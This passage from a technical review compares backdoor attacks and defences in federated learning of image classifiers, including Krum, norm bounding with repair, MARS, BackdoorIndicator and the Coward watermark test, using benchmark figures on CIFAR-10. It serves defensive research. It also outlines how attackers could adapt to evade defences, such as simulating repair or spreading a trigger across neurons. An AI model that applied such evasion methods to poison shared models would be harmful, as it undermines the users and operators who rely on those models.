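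Model replacement also raises a problem for the second proposition. Fenaux and colleagues classify model replacement as an attack with large updates and Neurotoxin as one with small updates, so repair should work better against Neurotoxin. Without Krum, however, repair reduced the patch trigger's ASR from 99.8% to 6.3% for model replacement but only from 100% to 99.0% for Neurotoxin. The size of a single update doesn't seem to reliably indicate how firmly the model has learned the backdoor.

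It is also debatable whether the attacker adapted to both parts of the defence. Fenaux and colleagues argue that it did, because it sends the largest malicious update that Krum will accept, which should make repair as hard as possible. But an attacker could instead train its backdoor to survive repair. Fenaux and colleagues tried one existing attack of this kind, Forget-Me-Not, with eight malicious clients and no filter, and repair reduced its ASR from 95.5% to 35.7%. This was a weak test, because the ordinary patch attack still had an ASR of 98.7% after the same repair. An attacker could also simulate the repair on its own data, much as Anticipate simulates honest training.

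None of the tests used fake clients, generated data or unrelated shadow data. The triggers were all artificial patterns, so the tests don't cover rare natural inputs such as images of Southwest planes, which norm bounding is known to handle poorly. The clean images came from the same dataset as the clients' images, but a real server would have to collect its own, and they might differ from the users' data.

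The results still support combining a norm bound with repair, particularly if attackers are rare. With one attacker among 20 clients in every round, the combination reduced ASR to between 13% and 17% and kept accuracy at 84%. That 5% share of attackers is far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for large populations of phones. Krum⁺ becomes more attractive when a fifth or more of the clients might collude and the operator can accept a less accurate model.

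### Rankings under common conditions

Fenaux and colleagues included every client in every round, which helps attackers who coordinate. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues instead selected clients at random and used the same conditions for every attack and defence. After the model had converged, they trained it for another 300 rounds with the defence switched on so that it could adjust. The attack then began and lasted 300 rounds.

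The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In the first column of figures, each attacker acted in only one round and boosted its update. In the other columns, attackers acted whenever the server selected them. A3FL optimises the trigger against the current global model, and IBA trains a network to generate triggers.

| Defence | Patch, single boosted attack | Patch, repeated | Split trigger, repeated | A3FL, repeated | IBA, repeated |
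|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 58.2 | 37.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Norm bounding | 0.0 | 48.9 | 9.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RFA | 23.3 | 81.0 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 86.5 | 22.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

Of the two patch attacks, norm bounding stopped only the boosted one, and Krum stopped only the repeated one. Dao and colleagues explain that boosted updates are far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum may select one of them. On handwritten characters, however, Krum stopped both attacks.

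The split trigger did worse than a complete one with the same number of pixels. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random selection, because attackers holding different pieces rarely take part together. When the researchers brought the attackers together, as in the original experiments, the split trigger worked better and lasted longer. Lian and colleagues traced most of the split attack's reported advantage to its additional attackers.

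Several defences appear to make the repeated patch attack stronger, but this may have more to do with the server learning rate than with the defences. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for the defences that use one, so the others may have applied each update more fully. In a separate test without a defence, they found that a higher rate made the backdoor grow faster during the attack and fade faster afterwards. The trimmed mean shows the same pattern. Its ASR was higher than with no defence, but it stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 rounds with no defence.

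IBA defeated almost every defence, partly because its triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has. On CIFAR-10, the triggers achieved an attack success rate of up to 60% before any attacker had sent a malicious update, and no limit on updates can prevent that part of the attack. The attackers need a communication channel to share the trigger generator with one another.

The robust learning rate was the only defence in the table that weakened IBA, so a ranking by ASR alone would put it near the top. But it may prevent the model from learning. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without an attack, main-task accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with norm bounding and 68.2% with Krum, but only 27.9% with the robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold. (These figures look more like CIFAR-10 results, although the paper's section heading suggests they are for handwritten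 characters.)

Errors in published code distort comparisons too. A3FL became much less effective after Dao and colleagues corrected a mistake that allowed impossible pixel values. They also found that 3DFed's code miscalculated the distances that DeepSight relies on, which made DeepSight look worse at detecting 3DFed than it is.

BackFed assumes that the server has no clean data, because Dao and colleagues consider such data incompatible with federated learning's promise of privacy. The benchmark therefore has no results for a norm bound combined with repair.

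### Defences that allow for a malicious majority

Krum and FLAME both rely on an honest majority. In the threat model for MARS, Wan and colleagues allow attackers to share their data and models and to make up more than half of the clients. MARS can in principle handle a malicious majority because it rejects the group of models whose neurons look most sensitive to a trigger, even if that group is larger. In a round with 12 malicious clients and eight honest ones, it should reject the 12 malicious clients' models.

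MARS estimates this sensitivity from an upper bound. If a trigger turns image x into x̃, the average change in the output of neuron k in layer l is at most

Lₖ · (L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₗ₋₁) · E‖x − x̃‖₂

Here Lₖ is the neuron's Lipschitz constant and the other L's are the constants of the earlier layers. For example, if the neuron's constant is 5, two earlier layers have constants of 2 and 3, and the trigger changes the image by 0.1, the neuron's output can change by at most 3. MARS uses only the neuron's own constant, because the other factors are the same for every neuron in the same layer of a model.

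MARS compares neurons' constants, which can differ between clients' models. These differences may usually be small because all clients start the round from the same global model. An attacker who knows the rule could try to keep each neuron's constant low by spreading the trigger's effect over many neurons. The high detection rates reported in the previous section are for 3DFed and CerP, attacks that constrain other properties of their updates.

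BackdoorIndicator, an earlier defence, takes a different approach. It trains the global model to label images unrelated to the task, then checks whether each client's training preserves those labels. Honest training should make the model forget them, while backdoor training with the same target class should preserve them. But models often make confident predictions for unfamiliar images, so an honest client's model can appear to have kept the planted labels. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, BackdoorIndicator caught 99% of malicious updates in the edge-case attack, but only 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. A server that rejected every update in rounds with an attacker would do about as well, because the tests had ten attackers among 100 clients and used ten clients per round.

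In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) reverse this test. They found that a model tends to lose its first backdoor when it learns a different one. Liu, Man and colleagues observed the same interference between attackers with different triggers. In each round, the server plants its own harmless backdoor, called a watermark. The server gives unrelated images fixed labels and teaches the model to switch to one chosen class when a secret pattern appears on them. Honest training should leave the watermark largely intact, while training on an attacker's backdoor should damage it. The server rejects models in which the watermark no longer works.

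Suppose the watermark works on 90% of the server's test images when the server sends out the model. If it still works on 85% after one client's training but only 20% after another's, the server keeps the first model and rejects the second. Confident answers to unfamiliar images are less of a problem here, because a high score makes the server more likely to keep a client's model. The server also judges each model separately, so its decisions should not depend on an honest majority or on differences between the attackers' updates.

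Li, Gu and colleagues showed why comparing updates can mislead in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, one attacker among 100 clients and ten clients per round. The attacker's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, so a norm bound tight enough to shorten the attacker's updates would have shortened most honest ones even more. Detection methods misjudged honest clients more often if their updates were long.

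Li, Gu and colleagues report that Coward makes significantly fewer misjudgements than earlier methods and resists attackers who adapt to it. DarkFed would be an interesting test of Coward, because DarkFed's fake clients train their models to reproduce the global model's answers on unrelated images. This could accidentally help preserve Coward's watermark, although the fake clients wouldn't know the server's secret pattern.

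### Which of these can work with secure aggregation?

Krum⁺, MARS and Coward require the server to inspect each client's update or model, which secure aggregation hides. BackFed also assumes the server has this access, so its results for Krum and the detection methods don't apply to a system where the server receives only the sum of the updates.

Norm bounding with repair does fit, because each of the two works with secure aggregation by itself, but the server still needs clean data.

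The median of means could also work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only each group's average and could aggregate each group separately. Fenaux and colleagues also tested a version that repeats the calculation with ten random groupings and averages the results. But if the server received averages for enough overlapping groups, it could solve for the individual updates that secure aggregation is meant to hide. With 2,000 clean images for repair, both versions failed against two attackers using a patch trigger, while the norm bound withstood them.
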